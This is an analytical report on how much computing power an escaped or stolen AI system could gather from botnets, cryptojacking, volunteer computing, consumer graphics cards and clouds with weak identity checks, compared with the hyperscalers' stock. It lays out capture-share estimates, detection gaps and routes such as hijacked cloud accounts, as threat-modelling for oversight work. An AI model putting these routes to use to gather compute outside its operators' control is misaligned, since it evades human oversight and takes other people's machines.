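# Computing power outside sanctioned control: botnets, cryptojacking, consumer graphics cards and lightly checked clouds

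## What the question is and how computing power is counted

An unsanctioned AI system is one that runs without the permission or control of any legitimate developer or operator. It might be a stolen copy of a company's model, or an agent that has escaped from the people running it. The number of chips it has limits how many copies of itself it can run, how fast they work and whether it could train a better version. Researchers call computing power for AI work *compute*. This report asks how much compute such a system could gather, and how that would compare with what legitimate owners hold. Most of the legitimate stock belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), according to the *AI Chip Owners* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

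People ask this question because a large legitimate share of computing power may offset the handicaps of defenders, who have to obey the law and leave other people's machines alone. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the more general assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, in which case a small pool of compute could matter more than its size suggests.

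The machines can be grouped by how someone gets access to them. Some owners donate computing time, as volunteers do when they let a science project use their home computers in idle hours. Others want payment, such as people who earned money by mining cryptocurrency on gaming computers. Mining means making guesses at a puzzle, and outsiders can work out how much hardware is mining from the total guesses per second (the hash rate). Other machines are used without the owner's consent. A botnet is a network of infected machines controlled by one operator, cryptojacking is mining on other people's computers without permission, and attackers also hijack cloud accounts and whole clusters. Finally, anyone with money can rent chips from a cloud provider, most easily from one that neglects "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which verify who is renting.

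A hybrid arrangement, in which a local machine carries out the actions while a large model in someone's cloud does the reasoning, is hard to fit into this comparison. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on how outsiders might detect an AI that has escaped control, describes a consensus among its interviewees around this arrangement. The agent needs hardly any compute of its own, but the provider keeps the chips and can shut them off, so the agent has not gathered compute in the sense that matters here.

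### Operations, number formats and memory

A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. The figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number, usually 64, 32, 16 or 8. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip store more numbers and do more operations per second.

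Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers. AI can use much less precise ones, both in training, which makes a model by adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that store what it has learned), and in inference, which runs the finished model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for inference and for training at the major labs.

Memory is a separate limit, because a graphics card works quickly only on what fits in its video memory (VRAM), the fast memory on the card itself. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 8 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, excluding working space. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantization, and it lets people run many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a gaming computer. Counting only graphics cards misses computers with unified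 memory, one pool that the processor and the graphics unit share, and the many laptops and phones that contain a neural processor (NPU), a low-power unit for AI calculations.

### What a gaming card is worth in H100s

Figures in operations per second are hard to read because the numbers are so large, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the data-centre chip that dominated the AI market in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate.

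The same division works for consumer cards, though the result depends heavily on the format. The table's figures for the SXM version of the H100 come from NVIDIA's published specifications, those for the RTX 4090 from NVIDIA's technical description of the card, and most of those for the RTX 4060 from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4060 Full Specs*. The RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, and TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060* classes the RTX 4060 as midrange.

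| | H100 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4060 | 4090 ÷ H100 | 4060 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, teraFLOP/s | 34 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 82.6 | 15.1 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 | 330 | 60.5 | 0.33 | 0.061 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 661 | 121 | 0.33 | 0.061 |
| Video memory, GB | 80 | 24 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 3,350 | 1,008 | 272 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

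The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is faster than the H100 on 32-bit arithmetic. On 64-bit arithmetic, 26 of them match one H100, because NVIDIA gave the gaming card only enough 64-bit circuitry for programs that need it to run correctly. The H100 leads at 16 and 8 bits because of its tensor cores, which only multiply the large grids of numbers that AI models depend on. An RTX 4090 therefore counts as a third of an H100e, and an RTX 4060 as about a sixteenth.

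Comparisons based on the table can go wrong in three ways. First, dividing a pool's 32-bit total by the H100's 32-bit rate gives 3.7 times too many H100e for either card. Second, "32-bit" is ambiguous, because the H100's tensor cores have their own format, TF32, which runs at about 495 teraFLOP/s. Measured against that rate, the RTX 4090 equals 0.17 of an H100 instead of 1.23. Third, some published speeds assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros in a model, and count the skipped work as done. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits for the H100, but the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that starred figures like this one halve without sparsity. Comparing an H100's speed with sparsity to a gaming card's speed without it makes the gaming card look half as useful as it is.

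The conversion for the RTX 4090 has some outside support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI development, equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. The 8-bit figure for the RTX 4060, 120.9 teraFLOP/s, comes from a third party, HMC Tech. Scaling down the RTX 4090's rate by cores and clock speed gives the same number, using the 3,072 cores and 2.46 GHz listed for the RTX 4060 in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4060 Family* (2023). TechSpot gives the card's memory bandwidth as 272 GB/s and HMC Tech gives 288, but the difference does not affect the results here.

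Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy that rests on published specifications. It says the choice of number format seldom matters, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. For these cards, that is true between 16 and 8 bits but not between 32 and 16, and gaming cards compare most favorably at 32 bits.

Prices give a rough idea of how much operations per second leave out as a measure. Sixteen RTX 4060s nearly match one H100 on that measure and cost about $4,800 at the $299 launch price TechSpot lists. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates an average price of about $25,000 for chips of the H100's generation, using figures that NVIDIA's chief executive disclosed. The $4,800 excludes the computers the cards need, and NVIDIA earns a large margin on data-centre chips. But H100 buyers also pay for 80 gigabytes of memory in one place and fast links between chips, which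 operations per second don't capture.

Some analysts exclude weaker chips entirely. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, counts only chips with a Total Processing Performance (operations per second multiplied by bits) of at least 4,000, and also sets a minimum for performance per area of silicon. An H100 scores about 15,800. An RTX 4090 scores roughly 5,300 and meets both minimums. An RTX 4060 scores under 1,000, so a million of them count as 61,000 H100e under Epoch AI's rule and as zero under AI 2027's. I see no neutral choice between these rules, because the right one depends on whether the job can run on small cards.

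### From chips that exist to work they could do

A simple product takes an estimate from the stock of machines to the work an unsanctioned system could get out of them:

**usable compute = stock × capture share × share of machines suited to the job × fraction of time online × efficiency**

Take an invented country with 20 million gaming computers, each holding one RTX 4060. Only the card's rating is real.

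At 0.061 H100e per card, the country's stock comes to 1.22 million H100e. This is nominal compute, meaning what the chips could do if all of them ran at once at peak specification. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its data-centre counts, so adding consumer cards to those counts doesn't count anything twice. Rented and hijacked data-centre chips are already in the counts, because Epoch AI tracks who owns a chip, not who uses it. A fair comparison has to subtract them from the legitimate total and add them to the unsanctioned one.

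*Capture share* is the fraction of the stock that someone brings under one purpose or one controller. A capture share of 1% would be 200,000 computers and 12,200 H100e. For a volunteer project, it is the share of owners who sign up. For a botnet, it is the infection rate, and for lightly checked clouds, it is the share of chips that a customer could rent without proving who they are.

*Share suited to the job.* If 40% of the captured computers have enough free memory and a good enough connection, the pool falls to 80,000 machines and 4,880 H100e. Of all the factors, this one varies most with the job. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that frontier-capable systems need at least 8 to 16 graphics processors in standard configurations, and 72 or more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text. Almost no lone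 gaming cards are suited to that job. Several interviewees also thought models on consumer hardware had extremely limited reasoning.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, instead argues that abilities once confined to frontier systems are now available on consumer devices. Using benchmark records for more than 5,000 downloadable models, Puri attributes this to quantization, other compression methods and software that lets a model work in steps. The two accounts mostly concern different questions. Running the best current model takes a cluster, but the level of ability a gaming card can support keeps rising, and plenty of harmful work may need only that level.

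*Fraction of time online.* Owners switch their computers off, play games on them, or notice something wrong and clean them. At 30%, an average of 24,000 machines are working at any moment, which together provide 1,464 H100e. The fraction depends a good deal on how quickly owners and security teams remove an intruder, and there is some reason to doubt that they are quick. An AI security engineer in *Signals in the Noise* said of years of attempts to automatically flag odd server or browser behaviour, "we never really succeeded at that".

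*Efficiency* is how much work a captured chip delivers compared with a data-centre chip of the same rating doing the same job. Data-centre chips also fall short of their rated peak, so comparing captured chips with the specification sheet would understate their relative performance. At an efficiency of 20%, which allows for slow links between homes, the pool comes to about 290 H100e. That is about 37 servers of eight H100s each, whose chips would cost around $7 million at Epoch AI's average price.

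Because the four fractions are multiplied together, their errors compound. If all four are too low by a factor of two, the true answer is 16 times higher, about 4,700 H100e. If some are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel, and a combined error of about fourfold is more typical. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for data-centre chips span a factor of two from bottom to top, so nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the estimate of scattered computing power.

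The factors also depend on one another. The suited share has to describe the captured machines, which may differ from the stock as a whole. Malware spreads most easily among old, neglected computers, which tend to have weak graphics cards. Volunteers and miners are more likely than the average owner to have a strong one.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Claims about the most compute an unsanctioned system could gather often disagree because people have different limits in mind. One limit is the total computing power of all existing chips, which is 1.22 million H100e in the invented country. The system could not physically exceed this total unless more chips arrived, but reaching it would mean controlling every gaming computer in the country.

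Another ceiling is the largest share anyone has ever captured. If the record there were 1%, this ceiling would be 12,200 H100e. This method rests on something people have actually done, but the record reflects their particular aims. A botnet operator who sends spam has no reason to keep recruiting machines once extra ones stop being profitable. A system seeking compute for its own sake might go further, or might provoke a much harsher response than spam ever did.

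The last is the most computing power that could do useful AI work if somebody captured everything. Twenty million machines, discounted for suitability, time online and efficiency, give about 29,000 H100e. Even without new chips, this ceiling rises whenever developers get the same ability out of less memory or fewer operations.

The estimate of 290 H100e is far below all of them, and less than 1/4,000 of the first. But a pool that small relative to the world's AI compute could be hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a small fraction of the total could fall within the margin of error of inspectors' detection methods, and that checking on even tens of AI chips would require making sure nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards.

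## How much AI compute the large data centres hold

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running, because a chip can take weeks or months to go into use after it is sold. Epoch AI therefore uses older sales figures to estimate that about 16 million H100e were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. By the same peak-speed measure, the invented country's 20 million gaming computers would equal about 6% of the chips sold.

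Epoch AI estimates that running all of those chips at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling, networking and other equipment. New York State's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts.

### How the estimates are made

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, it splits data-centre revenue among chip models, mostly using what the company tells investors, and then divides by estimated prices. According to the quarterly table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia sold an estimated 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, or roughly $23 billion. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so this model alone added 1.37 million H100e in three months.

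The prices and the revenue split are both uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and works out the total. The median becomes the headline figure and the middle 90% of results becomes the interval. For the B300 in that quarter, the interval runs from 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e. For Google's TPUv7, which was new at the time, it runs from 56,000 to 183,000. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips, but the table gives no interval for them because, as Epoch AI points out, nobody has built a simulation for them.

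Some of these errors cancel when the quarters are added up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all of Google's TPUs totalled almost 4 million H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. An error in the same direction every quarter, such as an assumed Nvidia price that is too high, would not cancel.

CoreWeave, the largest cloud specialising in AI, allows a partial check because it is publicly traded and discloses its power capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the company's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 corresponded to about 781,000 H100e. The ratio of chips to power at a Texas data centre that serves OpenAI gives 734,000. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The conversion from power to chips therefore seems sound for at least one company,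 but these checks don't test the world total.

The total leaves out small chip makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, which Epoch AI doesn't expect to matter much. It also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia's whole inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes the total only slightly too high, because the stock is growing so fast that old chips are a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips have been smuggled into China. These are missing from China's official share but included in the world total, because Nvidia recorded them as sales.

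Totals from different months are easy to mix up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave "more than 15 million" in January 2026, only months before the 20 million figure. Its Nvidia data stopped on 26 October 2025, so the total left out most of the last quarter of 2025, when sales were highest.

### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share was about 14 million H100 equivalents. Google alone had around 5 million, a quarter of the world's supply, mostly in its own TPUs.

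Estimating who bought Nvidia's chips takes more judgement than counting them. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half is divided among companies, and Epoch AI adjusts their estimates using each company's capital spending. For example, the analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed fixed, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025. Epoch AI thought this implausible during an AI building boom and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also assumes that hyperscalers get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average market price would buy, because they receive discounts.

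By this estimate, the hyperscalers own around 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips. Their overall share is higher because Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Their shares of both Nvidia compute and these in-house chips could fall. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from other customers, and Broadcom, which produces the TPUs for Google, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

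### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, so ownership figures barely reflect how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute the five largest AI developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom of interval |
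|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its compute is at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which Epoch AI follows closely. The labs inside Google and Meta have the widest intervals because their parent companies also use chips to rank adverts and posts, Google rents many of its chips to customers, and neither company publishes the split.

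OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses these figures to estimate OpenAI's computing power, assuming that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling some months before. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 lead to a similar result. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI says might add 25%.

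The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of the chips sold, or 38% of those running if the delay was one quarter. Likely uses for the rest include recommender systems, open-weight models run by other companies, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

This affects the argument about defenders from the strategy-stealing debate. An unsanctioned system competing with one developer might face as little as SpaceXAI's 0.6 million H100e. If the hyperscalers turned all their chips against it, it would face more than twenty times that. But the larger figure assumes that companies would switch off their advertising systems to free up the chips, which nobody has shown.

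### The other 29%

The remaining 29% was about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about 1 million, just over 5% of the world total. CoreWeave had about 0.85 million, including chips it had bought but not yet installed, and xAI had about 0.55 million. Tesla reported 120,000 for training, mainly for self-driving cars. That leaves roughly 3.3 million H100e, a sixth of the world's supply, and Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of it.

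Dozens of smaller AI clouds, often called neoclouds, may own most of that remainder. They overlap with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote to build AI capacity at home. Nvidia got 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from such projects, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. A company usually owns the chips, even when a government promotes the project.

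Universities and governments hold a small share of the computing power in AI supercomputers. Researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that both groups' shares had fallen while companies' share had risen.

China's share depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's 5% covers chips that Chinese companies bought officially. A later count, which uses customs records to work out where chips ended up, puts about 10% in China and 72% in the United States since 2022, as reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

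This compute doesn't have to belong to a hyperscaler to be under sanctioned control. CoreWeave's chips serve OpenAI and other customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI described a deal in which Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. Tesla uses its chips to train its cars. The owners know what the machines cost and can turn them off, and a Chinese company has as much control over its data centre as Microsoft has over its own.

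Hyperscaler ownership doesn't guarantee sanctioned use either. Someone who steals a customer's login to Amazon's cloud can use hyperscaler chips. The 29% is therefore a poor measure of the computing power open to an unsanctioned system, because it includes millions of well-guarded chips and leaves out some badly guarded ones. Smaller clouds may well be easier to rent from without much checking, though.

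### How concentrated they are

Large data centres also put their chips close together, which matters for work that needs fast links. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 became the largest in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100e, and an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had 300,000 by June 2025. In 2026 xAI was aiming for around 1.4 million at Colossus 2, which would exceed the nominal compute of all the gaming computers in the invented country combined.

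Chinese sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Carrying the total forward to late 2026

The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for the year. Later data suggest slightly slower growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier fit by Epoch AI gave 3.3-fold a year, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it started in 2022 and so included 2023, when additions grew about sixfold.

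Growth may have slowed further since, though the evidence isn't statistically significant. Nvidia was between generations, and Epoch AI notes that it had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Meanwhile, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

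If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. If 2.5 times as much is added in 2026, the stock would grow by about 33 million, to about 53 million by the end of the year. Another tripling of the stock would give 60 million. Epoch AI also used spending to estimate that capacity would grow two- to threefold in a year, which gives 40 to 60 million.

One published figure implies a higher total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026, using Epoch AI's data, that more than 60 large AI data centres represented about 12 million H100e, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of 44 million in July, while the trend above puts chips sold by then at about 33 million. Some of the 60 sites are still under construction, so the 12 million may include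 chips that haven't been installed, which would make the 44 million unreliable. If 44 million is right, though, the total could reach 70 million by the end of the year.

A reasonable baseline for late 2026 is 50 million H100e of AI chips sold, with a plausible range of 40 to 70 million. This assumes that additions kept growing at about the same rate as they have since 2024. If the hyperscalers also kept their 71% share, they own about 35 million. If the proportion of chips sold but not yet running is the same as at the end of 2025, between 30 and 40 million of the 50 million would be running.

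The baseline understates the data centres' capacity for some jobs, such as running AI agents. H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, and newer data-centre hardware has improved quickly at both. According to Epoch AI, an index that includes both shows capacity for running agents growing 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

A pool of scattered machines that doesn't grow shrinks every year as a share of the total. In late 2025, 200,000 H100e was 1% of the chips sold. A year later it is 0.4%, and a 1% share takes 500,000 H100e, or about 1.5 million RTX 4090s.

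## Donated machines: SETI@home and Folding@home

Volunteer computing means donating idle computer time to a project. SETI@home searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, and Folding@home simulates how proteins move. Their records show how many machines owners will volunteer when simply asked, and how long they keep them running.

### How volunteer computing works

A volunteer installs a small program, the client, which asks the project's server for a job. According to *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), the project's server cut recordings into pieces of about half a megabyte, each covering 107 seconds and a narrow band of frequencies. The client searched its piece for signals at up to 123,000 rates of frequency drift, because the planet's rotation would make a transmitter's signal drift. It sent back no more than 30 detections. The median job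 took nine minutes on an Nvidia graphics card and over two hours on a processor alone. Sending the data took seconds, even on a slow connection.

From 2005, SETI@home ran on BOINC, a free platform that many projects share. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes client software that owners should barely notice. It runs at the lowest priority, and on phones it works only when the phone is plugged in and fully charged.

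Volunteers' computers sometimes return wrong answers because of overheated chips, software bugs or people faking results to earn credit. BOINC therefore sends each job to two computers and accepts the answers if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. Different processors round numbers differently, so SETI@home allowed frequencies to differ by up to 0.1 Hz and signal strengths by up to 1%. Doing everything twice wasted half the computing power. SETI@home later stopped duplicating most jobs sent to computers with a run of verified answers, which cut the loss to a few percent. Anyone who computes on machines they don't control has to use some computing power to check the results.

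Anderson considers the method best for large numbers of separate jobs where only the overall rate of completion matters. It works badly for jobs that need a lot of memory or constant communication. Running or training a large AI model across many homes is one such job, because the model's parts have to keep exchanging results.

### From SETI@home to BOINC

SETI@home launched in May 1999. Worldwide press coverage over the next year brought it about one million active participants, and the number gradually fell once the coverage stopped. *HEP@Home*, which describes a physics system built on BOINC, put SETI@home's speed at 60 teraFLOP/s on about a million computers, five times that of a large supercomputer of the time. A single H100 GPU is slightly faster at 32-bit precision.

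As volunteers left between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but their combined speed rose from about 100 to 600 teraFLOP/s. Much of the gain came from graphics cards, which did about 86% of the project's computing on Windows machines. The project ranked volunteers on leader boards, and some bought computers with several graphics cards to climb them.

SETI@home stopped sending out jobs in 2020, after performing roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. At peak 32-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a day to do as many.

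BOINC as a whole was much larger. In December 2018, Anderson counted about 700,000 devices with 560,000 graphics processors. Together they averaged 93 petaFLOP/s across some 30 projects. (A petaFLOP/s is 1,000 teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s.) Most of the devices were modern, high-end computers.

The average is about 130 gigaFLOP/s per device, or 4% of the 3 teraFLOP/s that Anderson gives as the peak of a current model. Some of the gap comes from older machines and phones, so 4% is only a rough measure of the share of a donated computer's peak that a project can use. It is close to the 6% that time online and efficiency together gave in the invented country.

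Anderson thought volunteer computing could grow enormously. He put the combined peak of the more than 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops in existence at 6,000 exaFLOP/s. Studies suggested that 5 to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that desktops are available about 60% of the time. Multiplying these gives 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s, some 2,000 to 4,000 times what BOINC had. But BOINC's 700,000 devices were only 0.035% of that total number of computers. The estimate assumes every owner has heard of volunteer computing and ignores people who join and then leave.

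### Folding@home in spring 2020

Folding@home began in October 2000 and, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), attracted more than 40,000 participants in about a year. Its software splits a long protein simulation into many short ones that run independently, and researchers combine the results into a statistical map of the shapes the protein takes.

When the pandemic came, Folding@home turned to the proteins of the new coronavirus. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. They attribute the growth to people who felt helpless and wanted something to do. An Ars Technica article that Papa3 (2020) reposted on a forum gives 30,000 volunteers in February, 400,000 in March and another 300,000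 after that.

News coverage of the project's growth also encouraged more people to join. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, ended a news report by inviting AnandTech's readers to join the site's team, which was competing with another hardware site's team. Lockdown also left some computers unused. One volunteer in *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum, was running the software on a workstation that had sat idle since its owner began working from home on a laptop. This is an anecdote, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth came from idle office and gaming machines.

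Some of the growth didn't come from homes. Posters in another thread, *FAH has already outproduced all of 2019 in 1/3 the time*, were struck by the output of Nvidia's Saturn V supercomputer and of an account named "ec2spot", a name that suggests rented Amazon machines. The 2020 peak therefore overstates what private owners donated.

Donated machines joined faster than the project could supply them with work. Greg Bowman, who leads the project, told Ars Technica that the database ran out of simulations and that incoming results overloaded the servers. Ian Cutress of AnandTech commented under Shilov's article that storage bandwidth was the bottleneck, even after Microsoft had provided three new 100-terabyte servers that week.

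### What 2.4 exaFLOP/s was worth in H100s

On 13 April 2020, Folding@home announced that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOP/s, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). That is an "x86-equivalent" figure, an estimate of how many operations an ordinary PC processor would need to do the same calculations. The native figure, which counts the operations the graphics cards actually perform, is about half as large. The two figures for 8 April were 2.36 and 1.18 exaFLOP/s, according to TomJohnson's *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020).

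The native and x86 counts differ because a graphics card can compute functions such as exponentials in one step. Folding@home's question-and-answer page *FLOPS* lists an exponential as one native operation but 20 x86 operations, and a square root as one native operation but 15 x86 operations. Additions and multiplications count as one in both. If 100 native operations consist of 95 additions and multiplications and five exponentials, the x86 count is 95 + 5 × 20 = 195, nearly double.

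The project calculates both totals by multiplying the number of devices by an assumed speed for each, rather than by measuring the work done. Zimmerman and colleagues report assumed speeds of 0.0127 teraFLOP/s per processor core and 1.672 native teraFLOP/s per graphics card, or 3.53 x86 teraFLOP/s. These speeds are deliberately cautious; the GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach 5 native teraFLOP/s.

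The public device count was too high, though. It included every device that had returned a job in the previous 50 days, and reinstalling the software could create a new device. The owner of the idle workstation had only one computer folding, but the site listed 13 active clients over 50 days. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window. They found about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, and put the peak at 1.01 exaFLOP/s x86-equivalent. Their assumed speeds give a native figure of about 0.53 exaFLOP/s. If all 280,000 cards had matched a GTX 980, the native figure would have been about 1.4 exaFLOP/s.

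The GTX 980's 5 teraFLOP/s is its 32-bit speed, so the matching H100 rate is 67 teraFLOP/s. Dividing by another rate, or starting from the x86 total, gives very different answers:

| Folding@home total | H100 rate used | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 exaFLOP/s, x86-equivalent | 64-bit (34 teraFLOP/s) | 71,000 |
| 2.4 exaFLOP/s, x86-equivalent | 32-bit (67 teraFLOP/s) | 36,000 |
| 1.2 exaFLOP/s, native | 32-bit (67 teraFLOP/s) | 18,000 |
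| 0.53 exaFLOP/s, native, three-day count | 32-bit (67 teraFLOP/s) | 7,900 |
| 1.2 exaFLOP/s, native | 8-bit (1,979 teraFLOP/s) | 600 |

Converted like for like, the announced peak equals 18,000 H100s, while the more careful device count gives 7,900. Both figures compare cautious assumptions about the volunteers' cards with the H100's rated peak, so the pool was probably equivalent to somewhat more than 7,900 H100s. The first row shows the easiest mistake to make, because the announcement compared Folding@home with supercomputers, which are ranked on 64-bit arithmetic. Zimmerman and colleagues also put the project at five times the peak of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Gaming cards are so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that the pool would have trailed Summit on that measure, though protein simulations don't need 64-bit precision throughout.

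The last row is the most relevant to AI. Its figure of 600 H100e is based on the assumption that the volunteers' cards were no faster at 8 bits than at 32. Some were faster, so the figure is a lower bound.

Gaming cards have improved a lot at low precision since then. If 280,000 people each lent an RTX 4060 today, the pool would have a nominal compute of about 17,000 H100e, or 0.03% of the AI chips sold by late 2026. (The similarity to the 18,000 in the table is a coincidence.)

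### How quickly it faded

By about the start of June 2020, the x86 total had fallen from a peak of 2.6 exaFLOP/s to 2.19, according to posts in *Over 2 exaflops!*. The 50-day window hid most of the decline. A third-party tracker that one member followed showed the number of volunteers who had finished at least one job in the past week falling from 180,000 in late March to 100,000. Others blamed summer heat and people who had tried the software once and lost interest.

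The amount of finished work hardly changed, however. The member who reported the fall said that jobs had been scarce until about 12 May and that the loss of users had only shortened the wait for them. Another had watched the project's output for a month and found it steady. If they were right, much of the computing power in the April headline belonged to machines waiting for a job. Usable compute depended on how fast a central server could hand out work, a limit separate from the power of the machines in people's homes.

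By the end of October 2025, Folding@home had fallen to 12.9 native petaFLOP/s, or 24.8 in x86 terms. The native figure is about 1% of the native total in April 2020 and equals about 190 H100s at 32 bits. It is also well below the pre-pandemic level. *F@H OS Stats*, a forum thread from March 2020, records a native total of 47 petaFLOP/s just before an overnight update to the statistics page raised it tenfold. If the project still assumes the same speeds, the gap between its native and x86 totals implies that only about 6,400 graphics cards remain. In April 2026, LAR.SYSTEMS's *We Are Everything*, a third-party tracker, listed 9,361 active "folders" without defining "active".

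### The share that consent captured

Over a million devices is about 0.05% of Anderson's 2 billion desktops and laptops. The share was higher among suitable machines, because most computers lack a strong graphics card. If one in ten computers had such a card, the 280,000 that Zimmerman and colleagues counted were 0.14% of the strong cards.

SETI@home had also peaked at about a million participants, two decades earlier. The number of computers had grown enormously by 2020, but the number lent to the largest project had not. Korpela and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that "appropriate promotion and incentives" might bring in many millions of home computers. Folding@home had about as much promotion as any project could hope for, but it offered no money.

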